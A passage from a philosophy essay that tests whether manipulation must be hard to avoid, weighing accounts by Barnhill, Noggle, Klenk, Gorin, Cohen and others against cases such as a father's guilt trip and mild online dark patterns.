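A natural reply is that weak tricks are only attempts at manipulation. On this view, Mike tries to manipulate Janice but succeeds only if his influence is hard for her to avoid.

The reply relies on the difference between "manipulative", which can describe what an influencer does whether or not it works, and "manipulated", which describes what has happened to a target. *Manipulative Actions* defines manipulative action as a kind of attempt. One of its examples is Satan tempting the fasting Christ in the wilderness by reminding him that he could turn the stones into bread. In the biblical story Christ refuses, so Satan acts manipulatively without manipulating anyone. Barnhill also uses the word "manipulation" for attempts, for brevity.

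Someone who accepts the avoidability criterion can therefore restrict it to people who have been manipulated. If Janice laughs at her father's speech and flies to Brazil, nobody has manipulated her, so the case no longer counts against the criterion.

But in the version where Janice cancels, Mike has got everything he was trying to get, by the means he intended, so his manipulation was more than an attempt. Similarly, a poisoner who uses a dose that most people would survive has committed murder, not just attempted it, if his victim dies of the poison. The same reasoning applies to the patient who takes his medicine and the colleague who writes the report, because the slight influence on each of them also worked.

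The defender might say that these influences did not work in the way manipulation does. Janice might see through the speech, feel no guilt, and decide that keeping her father happy is worth more to her than a fortnight in Brazil. It would then seem wrong to say that he manipulated her into cancelling, because she acted on a reason she had weighed for herself. This is a fair point about some people who give in to tricks they have noticed, but it does not apply to Barnhill's Janice, who cancels because she feels guilty.

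Failed attempts are also a problem for the criterion. Mike is being manipulative even on a morning when Janice laughs at him, and a defender of the criterion has to explain why. Perhaps he was trying to influence her in a way that would be hard to avoid, which is roughly Rudinow's idea of playing on a "supposed weakness". But many people who try to influence others aim for less. The teenager knows that his parent can say no, and hopes for the best. The designer of a mild dark pattern may expect three quarters of customers to decline and be content with the rest. Neither thinks the target will be unable to resist, so their attempts would not be manipulative under this explanation.

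### Whether the people who gave in could have resisted

A better reply is about the people the influence moved. Some people may find it hard to avoid a trick that most avoid easily, and perhaps they are the ones who gave in. This is compatible with a small average effect, as in the earlier invented example of a message that moved 200 people out of 10,000.

Luguri and Strahilevitz's results give the reply some support. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated people. An obstacle that looks trivial to someone used to such screens may therefore have been a serious one for others. The researchers also varied the price of the plan and found that, when they used dark patterns, the price made no real difference to how many people accepted. A higher price is a stronger reason to refuse, so if people did not respond to it, perhaps they were unable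 to resist.

That last step is doubtful, because a person who never read the price would ignore it whether reading it was hard or easy. The result suggests that many people were not paying attention, which can happen for various reasons. Someone may have been too tired to resist easily, or she may not have bothered to look. In the second case, she seems to have been able to resist but didn't use that ability.

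Without independent evidence, the reply depends on inferring that these people found the influence hard to resist from the fact that they gave in. If that inference were valid, nobody could give in to something they could easily have resisted, but people often do. For example, a man on a diet may take a third biscuit when he could easily have pushed the plate away. Philosophers call such a choice "akratic" when a person acts against their own judgement of what they have most reason to do. *Manipulative Actions* describes ordinary temptation in these terms, as knowing what the best action is but having a stronger desire to do something else.

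Noggle's later account, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulative pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically, or against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen has doubts about this, and it may not be true of all such pressure. But the objection requires only that some manipulative pressure works this way, and that the target could easily have avoided some of these akratic choices.

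A sceptic could insist that nobody can act against her strongest desire at the time. If so, no successful influence is easy to resist, not even a polite request or a free loaf of bread, and the criterion would no longer distinguish manipulation from other successful influences.

The alternative is to test whether someone could have resisted separately from whether they did. Suppose a friend had bet Janice ten pounds that her father would talk her out of Brazil again. If that would have been enough to get her onto the plane, she could have resisted the speech fairly easily. This test makes the reply an empirical claim about particular people, and it is probably true of many who accepted Luguri and Strahilevitz's plan. But it would have to be true of everyone who has ever been manipulated by a feeble trick, which is hard to believe.

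This reply also has an odd consequence. Suppose two customers press the button marked "recommended" because of that label, though both would have preferred to keep their money. The first has clicked through hundreds of such screens and could easily have spotted the trick with a little more care, while the second had never seen one. On this reply, the website manipulated only the second customer, although the label influenced both in the same way. Experience usually protects people from manipulation by helping them resist it, but here it would protect the first customer even though she did not resist.

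### Nudges and bad manners

Some people would deny that the weak cases are manipulation. They might say that the pre-selected button is a nudge and that the nagging teenager is just being rude.

Thaler and Sunstein define nudges as easy to avoid, so the "only if" version of the criterion implies that no nudge is manipulative. This implication can't be used to defend the criterion, because the dispute is about whether an influence can be both easy to avoid and manipulative. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk thinks that some nudges are manipulative and that others, such as those that merely inform, plausibly are not. He considers the cafeteria nudge arguably manipulative, even though it is for the pupils' benefit. His account of manipulation concerns how the influencer chooses a method, not how hard that method is to resist.

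The cafeteria example will not persuade people who see nothing wrong with it, but the countdown timer is harder to excuse. Calling the timer a nudge would describe its effect on customers and the options it leaves them, but the timer would still be a lie about when the offer ends.

Calling the teenager's behavior bad manners does not rule out manipulation either. Unlike talking with one's mouth full, which manipulates nobody, his behavior is an attempt to influence his parent to get a phone. Noggle's list of Irving's tactics includes nagging, without requiring that it be hard to resist.

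Perhaps we hesitate to call faint flattery manipulative because so little is at stake, but the stakes affect how wrong it is, not whether it is manipulation. Cohen counts many harmless influences as manipulation, such as using non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more smoothly, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Anyone who agrees with him can call the compliment manipulative without thinking the colleague has much to complain about.

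A defender of the hard-to-avoid criterion could still reserve the word "manipulation" for influences that are hard to avoid, and accept that this departs from ordinary usage. Theorists sometimes have good reason to do that. But the claim would then be a proposal to use the word differently rather than a discovery about what people have been calling manipulation, and fitting the criterion would not be a reason to adopt it.

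### The threshold dilemma

The objection has less force if an influence counts as hard to avoid whenever it makes refusing even slightly harder. Mike's breakfast speech meets this standard, since Janice has to shrug off some guilt that she would not otherwise have felt. An extra click and the nurse's flirting meet it too.

Many innocent influences also meet the weaker condition of making refusal slightly harder. A polite request makes it slightly awkward to say no. A friend who points out a good reason for doing something may leave you feeling a little foolish if you refuse. Barnhill describes bakery staff who put fresh cookies in an open window to draw people in with the smell, and someone who asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious way. Both presumably make it a bit harder to walk away, but she does not count the bakery as manipulation, and she thinks the flirtatious request need not be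 manipulative either.

Even a carefully chosen threshold somewhere in between fails, as Barnhill's companion to the Brazil story shows. In this version, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father finds out and spends a weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should give the money back. She feels very guilty and returns it. Barnhill says that her father does not manipulate her, and most people would agree.

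A weekend of deserved guilt is surely harder to resist than one clumsy speech over breakfast. So any threshold low enough to count the speech about Brazil as manipulative would also count the talk about the stolen money. No threshold can fix this, because difficulty of resisting ranks the two cases in the wrong order.

Anyone who defines manipulation by how hard an influence is to avoid faces a dilemma, because a high threshold misses weak manipulation and a low threshold includes innocent influence. The "only if" version is less vulnerable to this problem because it does not claim that everything above the threshold is manipulative. A defender can say that manipulation always makes refusing at least slightly harder and that innocent influences often do so too, which is consistent with the bakery and stolen money examples.

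This retreat saves the "only if" version but makes it nearly uninformative. If almost every influence that works is at least slightly hard to avoid, knowing that an influence passes the test barely helps us tell whether it is manipulative. Some other condition would have to explain the difference between Mike's two conversations with his daughter. The definitions to consider next are meant to identify that condition directly.

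Manipulation may not have to make an option even slightly harder to refuse. Barnhill also describes a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. She counts this as manipulation, unlike the bakery. A buyer influenced by the smell likes the house more, but it is not clear that refusing has become harder for her, since she can still leave without making an offer. If wanting something more counts as finding it harder to refuse, then every influence that makes an option more attractive makes it harder to refuse, including accurate information about it. Otherwise, some manipulation does not make refusing harder at all.

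### Degrees of manipulation

One can also drop the threshold and say that an influence is manipulative to the degree that it is hard to avoid. Faint flattery is then slightly manipulative because it is slightly hard to avoid. The weak cases are no longer counterexamples, provided that each takes at least some effort to resist.

Influences that are harder to resist sometimes do seem more manipulative. Klenk describes Mark, a horrible cook who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." That is much harder to resist than a compliment about a report, and it seems much more manipulative. Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive design was harder to decline than their mild one, and many people would also call it more manipulative.

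Cohen offers independent support for the idea that manipulation comes in degrees. He argues that influences lie on a continuum from clear cases of manipulation to clear cases of something else, with no sharp boundary. According to the encyclopedia, where an influence falls depends on several features, including whether it exploits the target's psychological vulnerabilities, how transparent it is, whether its effects are unwanted, and how far it departs from what people would expect in the situation. The continuum does not measure how hard an influence is to avoid, although some of these features often make it harder. An influence could have several of them and still be easy to shrug off, as a sly and unwelcome remark usually is.

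A scale of avoidability also gives the wrong result when what makes an influence hard to avoid is harmless or merely tedious. It would rank the talk about the stolen money, which is not manipulative at all, as more manipulative than the speech about Brazil. Or suppose two websites sell the same subscription. One makes customers wait through a dull thirty-second screen, plainly labelled as such, before they can decline. The other lets them decline with one click but falsely tells them that their friends have all subscribed. Sunstein would call the dull screen "sludge", his word for making an option needlessly difficult in order to put people off. The screen is more trouble to get past than the lie, at least for customers who doubt the claim about their friends, but the lie seems more manipulative.

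The degree version does better if we apply it only to influences that are manipulative for some other reason. If two guilt trips are both undeserved, the one that is harder to shake off may well be more manipulative. If two lies are about the same subscription, the more manipulative one may be the one customers are less likely to see through. This claim allows weak influences to be manipulative to a small degree, so they are not counterexamples to it. But we can't use it to show that Mike manipulated Janice over Brazil but not over the stolen money, because to apply it we must already know which of his speeches was a guilt trip.

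## Definitions of manipulation that do not rely on avoidability

Mike manipulated Janice over Brazil but not over the stolen money. An obvious explanation is that only the theft gave her something to feel guilty about. A definition based on that explanation would not depend on how hard either speech was to resist. Most definitions of manipulation are similar, and depend instead on what the influencer hides, how the influence affects the target's reasoning, or why the influencer chose it.

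Two cases that are difficult for the avoidability criterion can also test other definitions. A definition should count Mike's one clumsy speech over breakfast as manipulative when Janice gives in to it, even though she could easily have resisted it. Showing a student Euclid's proof should not count as manipulation, although the student cannot help being convinced.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. They imagine a woman who loves martinis but should not drink. One group of friends parades fine martinis in front of her until she has one. Another group wants her to stay sober, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum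 think only the second group manipulates her. It moves her towards what she agrees is the better decision, but she does not know anyone is steering her, and she would feel played if she found out.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the definition of manipulation as hidden influence but gives a good argument for it. If the target willingly goes along with an influence that is not hidden, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. So it seems that manipulation must be hidden to differ from both.

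The main counterexample is an open guilt trip, such as the one Mike tries on Janice. Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* gives a harsher example. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he does not hide that he wants her to relapse. She relapses after a stressful event, and he gets the job.

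Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum deny that a temptation or guilt trip is manipulation when the target knows about it. They argue that if she cannot resist it, the influencer has coerced her, and if she can resist but does not, she has simply acted on bad reasons. This reply classifies open influences by whether the target can resist them, so it relies on avoidability to answer the main counterexample to a definition that was supposed to do without it.

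Neither half of the reply is convincing. Adams does not threaten Wilson, and if an open influence were coercive whenever its target could not resist it, the teacher would be coercing her student. It is also unclear why being moved by a bad reason should rule out manipulation, since people who fall for a lie often act on bad reasons too.

In a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the three philosophers add that people who openly tempt or guilt others have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but Adams hides nothing, and a teenager who nags for a phone wants his parent to know what he is after.

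The definition also contains a kind of avoidability. In the shorter paper, an influence is hidden if its targets are not aware of it "and" could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand their decision. Suppose neither of the two customers who press a button because of its "recommended" label realizes that the label is steering her, but the more experienced one could easily have worked it out. The website then manipulates only the other. The longer paper has "or" instead of "and", so a target's lack of awareness is enough, and the website manipulates both. Only the "and" version makes manipulation depend on how hard an influence is to notice. Even on that version, a manipulative influence need not be hard to resist, since Jacob walked past the snacks without knowing that anyone had placed them to tempt him.

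Writers also disagree about what has to be hidden. Sunstein asked whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets must explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that people already understand roughly why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them so that smokers would take up drinking instead. On this view, someone can be unaware of the psychology without being manipulated, as long as her ordinary assumptions about the influence are reliable.

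Some writers say that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, even if the influence is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this view to Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield. Whitfield requires only that the manipulator can plausibly deny his intention. His version covers a guilt-tripper who insists that he was just sharing his feelings, but not the teenager.

A hidden influence can be arbitrarily weak. The woman in the example could easily have ignored the articles about calories. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as a "success concept", meaning that a trick manipulates someone only if they fall for it. Because outsiders often cannot tell whether a trick worked, Susser and his colleagues also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A hidden trick that nobody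 could expect to work would not qualify, so strength of effect matters a little when they assess practices.

They accept that, on their definition, open pressure is not manipulation. When Uber's drivers tried to log off, the company sometimes told them they were only a few dollars short of some arbitrary total. The three philosophers write that drivers may experience this as manipulative, but that it is not, because it is neither hidden nor significantly targeted. By the same reasoning, Mike would not count as manipulating anyone.

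### Influence that bypasses or misdirects reason

Another definition is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. In one of Gorin's examples, someone plays upbeat music because he enjoys watching a friend tap her foot to it. Her reasoning plays no part in the tapping. If manipulation must bypass reason this completely, the definition excludes the proof, but it also excludes Mike's speech, because Janice thinks about what her father has said before she cancels.

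A looser version, which covers any non-rational influence, includes Mike's speech but also lets the interviewee's good suit back in.

Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass reason. In one example, a researcher who is struggling to recruit dying patients tells them, truthfully, that a new drug has worse side effects than their current one but lets people live twice as long. He does not mention that this means two months instead of one. The researcher's strategy depends on patients seeing that a longer life is a reason to take the drug. One could say that he subverts rather than bypasses their reasoning, by withholding a fact they need.

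Gorin then describes manipulators who withhold no relevant facts. In one example, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. A defender of the subversion view could answer that Jacques's reasoning still failed, because the purpose of reasoning is to lead people to what they really have reason to do, and he was wrong to think that life without God is worthless.

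Gorin therefore adds a case in which the target ends up with well-founded beliefs. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and until then he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. Gorin thinks this person manipulates you each time, although you come to believe only what an ideally informed and rational person would believe.

The politician who campaigns insincerely for the environment raises the same difficulty. Her voters respond reasonably to good arguments, and Klenk uses her to illustrate Gorin's point that a manipulator can "hijack" reasoning that is working properly.

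These last two examples may not show as much as Gorin and Klenk think. The liar's target also comes to believe that the liar is trustworthy, which an ideally informed person would not believe. The politician's arguments show that someone should protect the environment, but voters choose her because they assume she will protect it, and her indifference makes that less likely.

Klenk considers the reply that the voters have broken a norm against acting on insincere influences. He objects that this is close to a norm against being manipulated, so it cannot explain manipulation. But the ordinary norm that beliefs should be true can explain what went wrong. To remove the false belief, suppose that her party will force her to carry out the policy whatever she thinks. The voters then get what they reasonably expected, and it is less clear that she has manipulated them.

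Gorin himself proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. If a manipulated person does what she has good reason to do, that is a matter of "normative luck". The politician would presumably have argued for coal mines if they had been more popular. Mike easily counts as a manipulator on this test, since he has given much the same speech about every trip Janice has taken, whatever its merits. The teacher does not, because she would not have presented the proof if it had contained a mistake. But on Gorin's view, a swindler who showed a student the same proof to win her trust would be manipulating her. If so, a person who gives a good argument may still be a manipulator.

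According to the encyclopedia, Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo also define manipulation by its effect on how people respond to reasons. For Hanna, at least some types of manipulation involve intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Renzo (2025) requires that the influencer intentionally interfere with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. His definition therefore seems to cover a patient who takes his heart medicine because a nurse flirts with him. Neither definition depends on how hard the influence is to resist.

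The encyclopedia objects that we cannot evaluate such accounts until we know which kinds of reasons matter. For example, a parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging is responding to a real reason, since peace is worth something. If only reasons that concern the phone itself count, the teenager has led his parent away from them, but if every reason counts, he may only have given his parent another one.

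### Trickery and whose standards it violates

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what we believe we have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings. This account explains what lies, temptations and guilt trips have in common, and it does not require the influencer to move the levers far or make them hard to move back. Teaching Euclid's proof does not count as manipulation on this account, since the teacher is trying to give the student a true belief.

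Barnhill's version adds that the target falls short in ways that are "typically" not in her self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present case. The word "typically" allows Barnhill to say that the nurse manipulates the heart patient for his own good, as long as this kind of influence usually works against people's interests.

The influencer and the target may disagree about the ideal settings for the target's attitudes. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for emotions, because reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He also rejected the target's own standards, because an influencer who did not know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her. He therefore chose the influencer's standards. Werner (2024) restates the view in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* as the claim that A manipulates R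 if and only if A intentionally influences R's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what A considers ideal for R.

Whether Mike manipulates Janice then depends on what he believes. He manipulates her if he knows that she has nothing to feel guilty about, but not if he sincerely thinks that a good daughter would feel guilty about frightening her parents, even if he says the same words in both cases. Noggle accepted a similar conclusion about self-important people who sulk to get attention. He wrote that they are not acting manipulatively if they really believe that they deserve the attention.

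Werner thinks this is implausible in more serious cases. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to make her feel afraid and insecure. The principal sincerely believes that she ought to feel that way, so on Noggle's account he does not manipulate her. Werner then imagines an extreme egotist, Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they are most useful to him. On Noggle's account, Egon can never manipulate anyone as long as he uses them to serve himself. More generally, the more self-centred someone's view of what is good for others, the less of their behaviour the account counts as manipulation, and Werner thinks it should count more.

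Noggle's account may also classify too much as manipulation. One day, out of professional habit, the principal treats the student with respect and helps her learn, although he still believes that it would be better for her to remain uneducated. Werner argues that this is manipulation on Noggle's account. A defender could reply that the principal is not trying to lead her astray when he acts out of habit. But that reply does not help with his earlier behaviour, which seems manipulative although he was not trying to lead her astray then either.

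Werner also objects that Noggle's account gives too little guidance to someone who wants to avoid manipulating people. She is supposed to consult her own view of what is ideal for the other person. She could ask what would be ideal if she were in his place but kept her own values, which may have little to do with what is good for him. Or she could imagine having his values too, but then she is hardly using her own standards. Noggle does not explain how she should combine her standards with his values.

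An objective standard would avoid some of these problems, and Hanna defends one. But on such a view, an influencer could manipulate someone by moving her towards an attitude that they both, after careful thought, sincerely consider ideal. Werner finds that counterintuitive too. He thinks a mixture of standards, like Barnhill's, is more promising but harder to spell out.

Nagging is a problem for this definition whichever standard we use. When a teenager nags a parent for a phone, the parent knows that the teenager wants one, believes nothing false about phones, and is irritated to about the right degree. Klenk makes a similar point about a case in which Mark threatens to hurt himself if his wife refuses his cooking. He also argues that a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants pupils to eat salad, not to have faulty attitudes, and that it is a side effect if they choose it for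 a poor reason.

One response is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases, but it does not explain why we use the same word for both. It also leaves open how much pressure counts as manipulation.

### Pressure as a way of inducing mistakes

Noggle's Mistake Account, set out in a 2025 book, is meant to explain what trickery and pressure have in common. On this account, manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery gets her to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets her to choose against her own better judgment (akrasia).

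Even weak pressure can lead someone to act against her better judgement, because akratic choices do not require an overpowering desire. A man may take a third biscuit while thinking he shouldn't, even if the temptation is mild. Similarly, a parent may give in to her teenager's second evening of nagging for a phone, even though it is easy to withstand. Perhaps she does so because giving in brings relief at once, whereas the cost of the phone will not appear until next month's bill. Michael Cholbi suggests a different explanation, that resisting temptation wears people down until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. That might explain why a parent gives in on the twentieth evening, but it is less helpful in explaining why she gives in on the second.

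On the Mistake Account, whether the teenager manipulated his parent also depends on what she thought when she gave in. If she believed that she should refuse and bought the phone anyway, he manipulated her. If she decided that a quiet house was worth buying the phone, she made no mistake, so he did not manipulate her, even though he nagged in the same way and got the same result.

Strong pressure may be a bigger problem for Noggle's account than weak pressure. If Mark might really hurt himself, it isn't irrational for his wife to eat a bad lunch to prevent it. The worse the consequences of refusing, the more likely it is that giving in is sensible. So the account seems to fit a weak guilt trip better than serious emotional blackmail, which most people would call a clearer case of manipulation. Noggle would have to find some other mistake in her choice, or argue that the threat is coercive.

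The Mistake Account also conflicts with the view that manipulation is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that if the woman drank the martini out of weakness of will, but was aware of the struggle and took part in it, the final choice was clearly her own, so her friends did not manipulate her. For Noggle, pressure is manipulative precisely when it works through such a choice. The two sides disagree about whether a choice can be one's own and still be a mistake that someone else induced, as Janice's decision to cancel her trip seems to be.

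The account leaves open whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. Werner observes that an earlier version from 2020 seems neutral on this, and that Noggle presented it as an extension of his original view. Mike's sincere belief that Janice should feel guilty may therefore still be a problem for the account, but Euclid's proof is not, because the student who accepts it makes no mistake by anyone's standards.

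### Careless influence

A definition can also cover both trickery and pressure by focusing on the influencer's attitude. The encyclopedia describes Marcia Baron's suggestion that manipulativeness is a vice, a tendency to go too far in trying to influence other people. But someone can go too far without manipulating anybody, for example by continuing to give a friend good arguments after she has asked him to stop.

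In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless in the sense that revealing reasons to the target is not why they choose their method. A method reveals reasons if it makes her more likely to do what she has reason to do, because she recognizes those reasons. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion. Klenk compares manipulation to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

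He states the idea as two conditions, and holds that an influencer manipulates if he violates either of them:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer used the method, it would reveal reasons to the target.

Mike violates the first condition because he would have made his speech whether or not it helped Janice see a reason to stay at home. The teenager presumably violates it too, since he nags because it works. It makes no difference how strong their influence is, whether it is hidden, or what mistake the target makes. Klenk also allows that people can manipulate unintentionally, when they are so intent on getting their way that they sulk or charm others without planning to. The teacher satisfies both conditions, assuming she uses the proof because it shows the student why the theorem is true.

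Klenk imagines that your only way of influencing Mr Spock, the relentlessly logical *Star Trek* character, is to send him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to him, so under the first condition you could never count as manipulating him. Klenk thinks this is wrong, because people can use good methods for bad ends, so he adds the second condition. But a proof satisfies that condition as well. His informal idea that manipulators do not care about revealing reasons seems to handle proofs sent for bad ends better than his formal conditions do.

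The same idea seems to count too many people as manipulators. A drowning child screams because he is terrified, and he would scream whether or not it helped anyone recognize a reason to save him. On Klenk's first condition, the child appears to manipulate the swimmer who dives in. Klenk could say that the child did not choose a method at all, but then it is less clear how he can count people who sulk without thinking as manipulators. An interviewee who wears a good suit to make an impression is probably careless in Klenk's sense too.

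Klenk can accept some of these results, because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. He believes lovers may manipulate each other legitimately, and that parents often manipulate young children. He also denies that we must care about everyone's goals to avoid manipulating them. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine need not care about the aims of passers-by. But if manipulation includes dressing well for an interview, calling something manipulative is a much weaker criticism than it usually seems.

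### A concept without a sharp boundary

Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses at length, thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define manipulation. He argues that it is a cluster concept whose instances resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees. On his view, seeing an influence as manipulation means thinking that the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism fits it. How well the metaphor fits depends partly on the features that place an influence on Cohen's continuum, such as its transparency. The metaphor also fits better if the influencer intends to treat the person this way and gets into her head.

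Mike's speech has some of these features. He plays on Janice's guilt, and she does not want the effect it has on her. But he does so openly, and she has heard it all before. Cohen's account therefore seems to place him somewhere in the middle, however easily she could have resisted. The proof has almost none of the features. Although the student cannot help believing the theorem, she is convinced because she understands the steps, and the teacher has not exploited any weakness.

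This approach explains why people disagree about faint flattery and cafeterias. It is also hard to refute, because no feature is supposed to be necessary or sufficient, so a single counterexample cannot show that a feature is irrelevant. But two people could accept Cohen's list and still disagree about a case because they weigh the features differently. Cohen would reply that the concept of manipulation has no clear boundary, so a definition that always gave a definite answer would misdescribe it.

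Others think we can avoid the problem for practical purposes. Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition is often less important than identifying the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert similarly holds that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. On their approach, we could criticize Mike for making Janice feel guilty about something innocent without first deciding whether he manipulated her.

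### How the accounts compare

The verdicts below assume that Janice cancels because she feels guilty and that the parent gives in on the second evening. Several are inferences from the definitions, because the sources do not discuss these exact cases.

| Account | Mike's breakfast speech | Nagging for a phone | The teacher's proof | The insincere politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | No | Yes, if she hides her motive |
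| Bypassing reason completely | No | No | No | No |
| Failing to track reasons | Yes | Depends which reasons count | No | Yes, for Gorin |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | Yes, if he thinks the guilt undeserved | No | No | Only if she means to mislead voters about herself |
| Mistake Account | Yes, if the guilt is a mistake | Yes, if the parent acts against her better judgement | No | Only if she gets voters to misjudge her |
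| Careless influence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cluster concept | To some degree | To some degree | Hardly at all | To some degree |

None of these accounts counts the teacher's proof as manipulation, and none excludes it because the student could have resisted it. Some count Mike's speech as manipulation, at least under some conditions, because of how guilt affected Janice's decision or because of his attitude when he made her feel it. On those accounts, the speech would still count as manipulation if he had kept it up all weekend. The accounts that exclude the speech don't exclude it for being weak. On the hidden-influence view, even a whole weekend of open guilt-tripping would not be manipulation, however hard it was for Janice to bear.

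## Whether strength and avoidability decide how wrong an influence is

If Mike spends a whole weekend making Janice feel guilty about her holiday, he treats her worse than if he makes one clumsy speech over breakfast. Several definitions count both as manipulation. So the strength of an influence, or how hard it is to resist, might affect how wrong manipulation is even if neither determines whether the influence is manipulative.

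*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) claims that there are "no degrees in manipulation". Even if that is right, some cases of manipulation can still be worse than others, just as stealing a car is worse than stealing a pencil though both are equally theft.

### Success, stakes and contempt

Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, discuss companies that use artificial intelligence to analyse people's data and target them with messages. They think manipulation wrongs people because it undermines their autonomy by subordinating their will, and because the manipulator disrespects them by placing himself above them. In their view, manipulation is more serious when it is more successful and when the target ends up with a significantly worse option than she would otherwise have chosen.

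The point about options is hard to dispute. Janice loses a holiday, whereas Wilson, the recovering alcoholic whose rival tempted her to drink, loses her sobriety and a promotion. But manipulation is not always worse when it succeeds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Perhaps he should have found a better way to help her, but a manipulative tactic that was less likely to work would not have been better.

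How hard an influence is to resist matters even when it fails. If Janice holds out all weekend and flies to Brazil, her father has not changed her choice, but he has made her miserable for two days. A speech she could laugh at would not have harmed her.

Benn and Lazar also think that when manipulation succeeds, it is a graver wrong if the manipulator had expected a higher chance of success, other things equal. Suppose a salesman tricks Ben with a method he expects to work nine times out of ten. He tries another trick, which he expects to work one time in twenty, on twenty other people, and only Clara falls for it. Applied to this case, their argument goes like this:

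1. A failed attempt to manipulate someone is not much less wrong than a successful one that had the same chance of working.
2. So the salesman wrongs the nineteen people who didn't fall for the trick almost as gravely as he wrongs Clara.
3. Suppose that the chance of success makes no difference, so that he wrongs Clara as gravely as he wrongs Ben.
4. Then he wrongs each of the nineteen almost as gravely as he wrongs Ben.

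Benn and Lazar find this conclusion implausible because the nineteen have much weaker complaints than Ben, so they reject the supposition about Clara. They conclude that the salesman wrongs her substantially less than he wrongs Ben.

The premise about failed attempts is open to doubt, even on their own account. They hold that manipulation is wrong partly because of its effect on the target's autonomy, and the salesman had no such effect on the nineteen. That alone could explain why the nineteen have much weaker complaints than Ben. Clara, whom the salesman did manipulate, might have as much to complain about as Ben.

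Benn and Lazar think the chance of success matters because an attempt that might fail seems to them less disrespectful than one that is sure to work. But an attempt that is unlikely to work can still be very contemptuous. Suppose a landlord regards his tenant as a fool and tries to make her pay an invented "window tax". He puts his chances at one in fifty but tries anyway because he finds it funny. She sees through it at once. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine shows far less disrespect than the landlord, even if she is almost certain it will work.

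Benn and Lazar could reply that other things are not equal here, because the landlord feels contempt and the nurse does not. We can remove that difference by comparing him with a second landlord who feels the same contempt and tries the same fraud, but is confident that it will work. If he is confident because he thinks his tenant is even stupider, his confidence is part of the insult. If he is confident because he has forged an excellent letter from the council, he exposes her to a greater risk of losing her money but does not obviously respect her less.

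How wrong a weak attempt is also depends on why manipulation is wrong. The encyclopedia quotes Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers". If manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a device, the landlord acts wrongly even if he has little chance of success. Noggle instead thinks manipulation is bad because the mistakes it induces are bad. Success then matters a great deal, and the tenant made no mistake. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, so the seriousness of the landlord's attempt would depend on the tenant's right not to be defrauded.

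### Agreeing to something one could easily have refused

Consent can make an action permissible that would otherwise be wrong. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) opens with the examples of a guest who may take home an ornament because the host has given it to her, and a surgeon who may perform a risky operation because the patient has agreed to it. If someone is manipulated into consenting in such a case, a natural question is whether that person could easily have refused.

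Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, start from threats. A threat to splash someone's shoes with water would not invalidate her consent, because it is so weak that we would expect her to laugh it off. They suggest that a threat invalidates consent when we would no longer hold the threatened person morally responsible for what she does, roughly when she has no reasonable alternative to complying.

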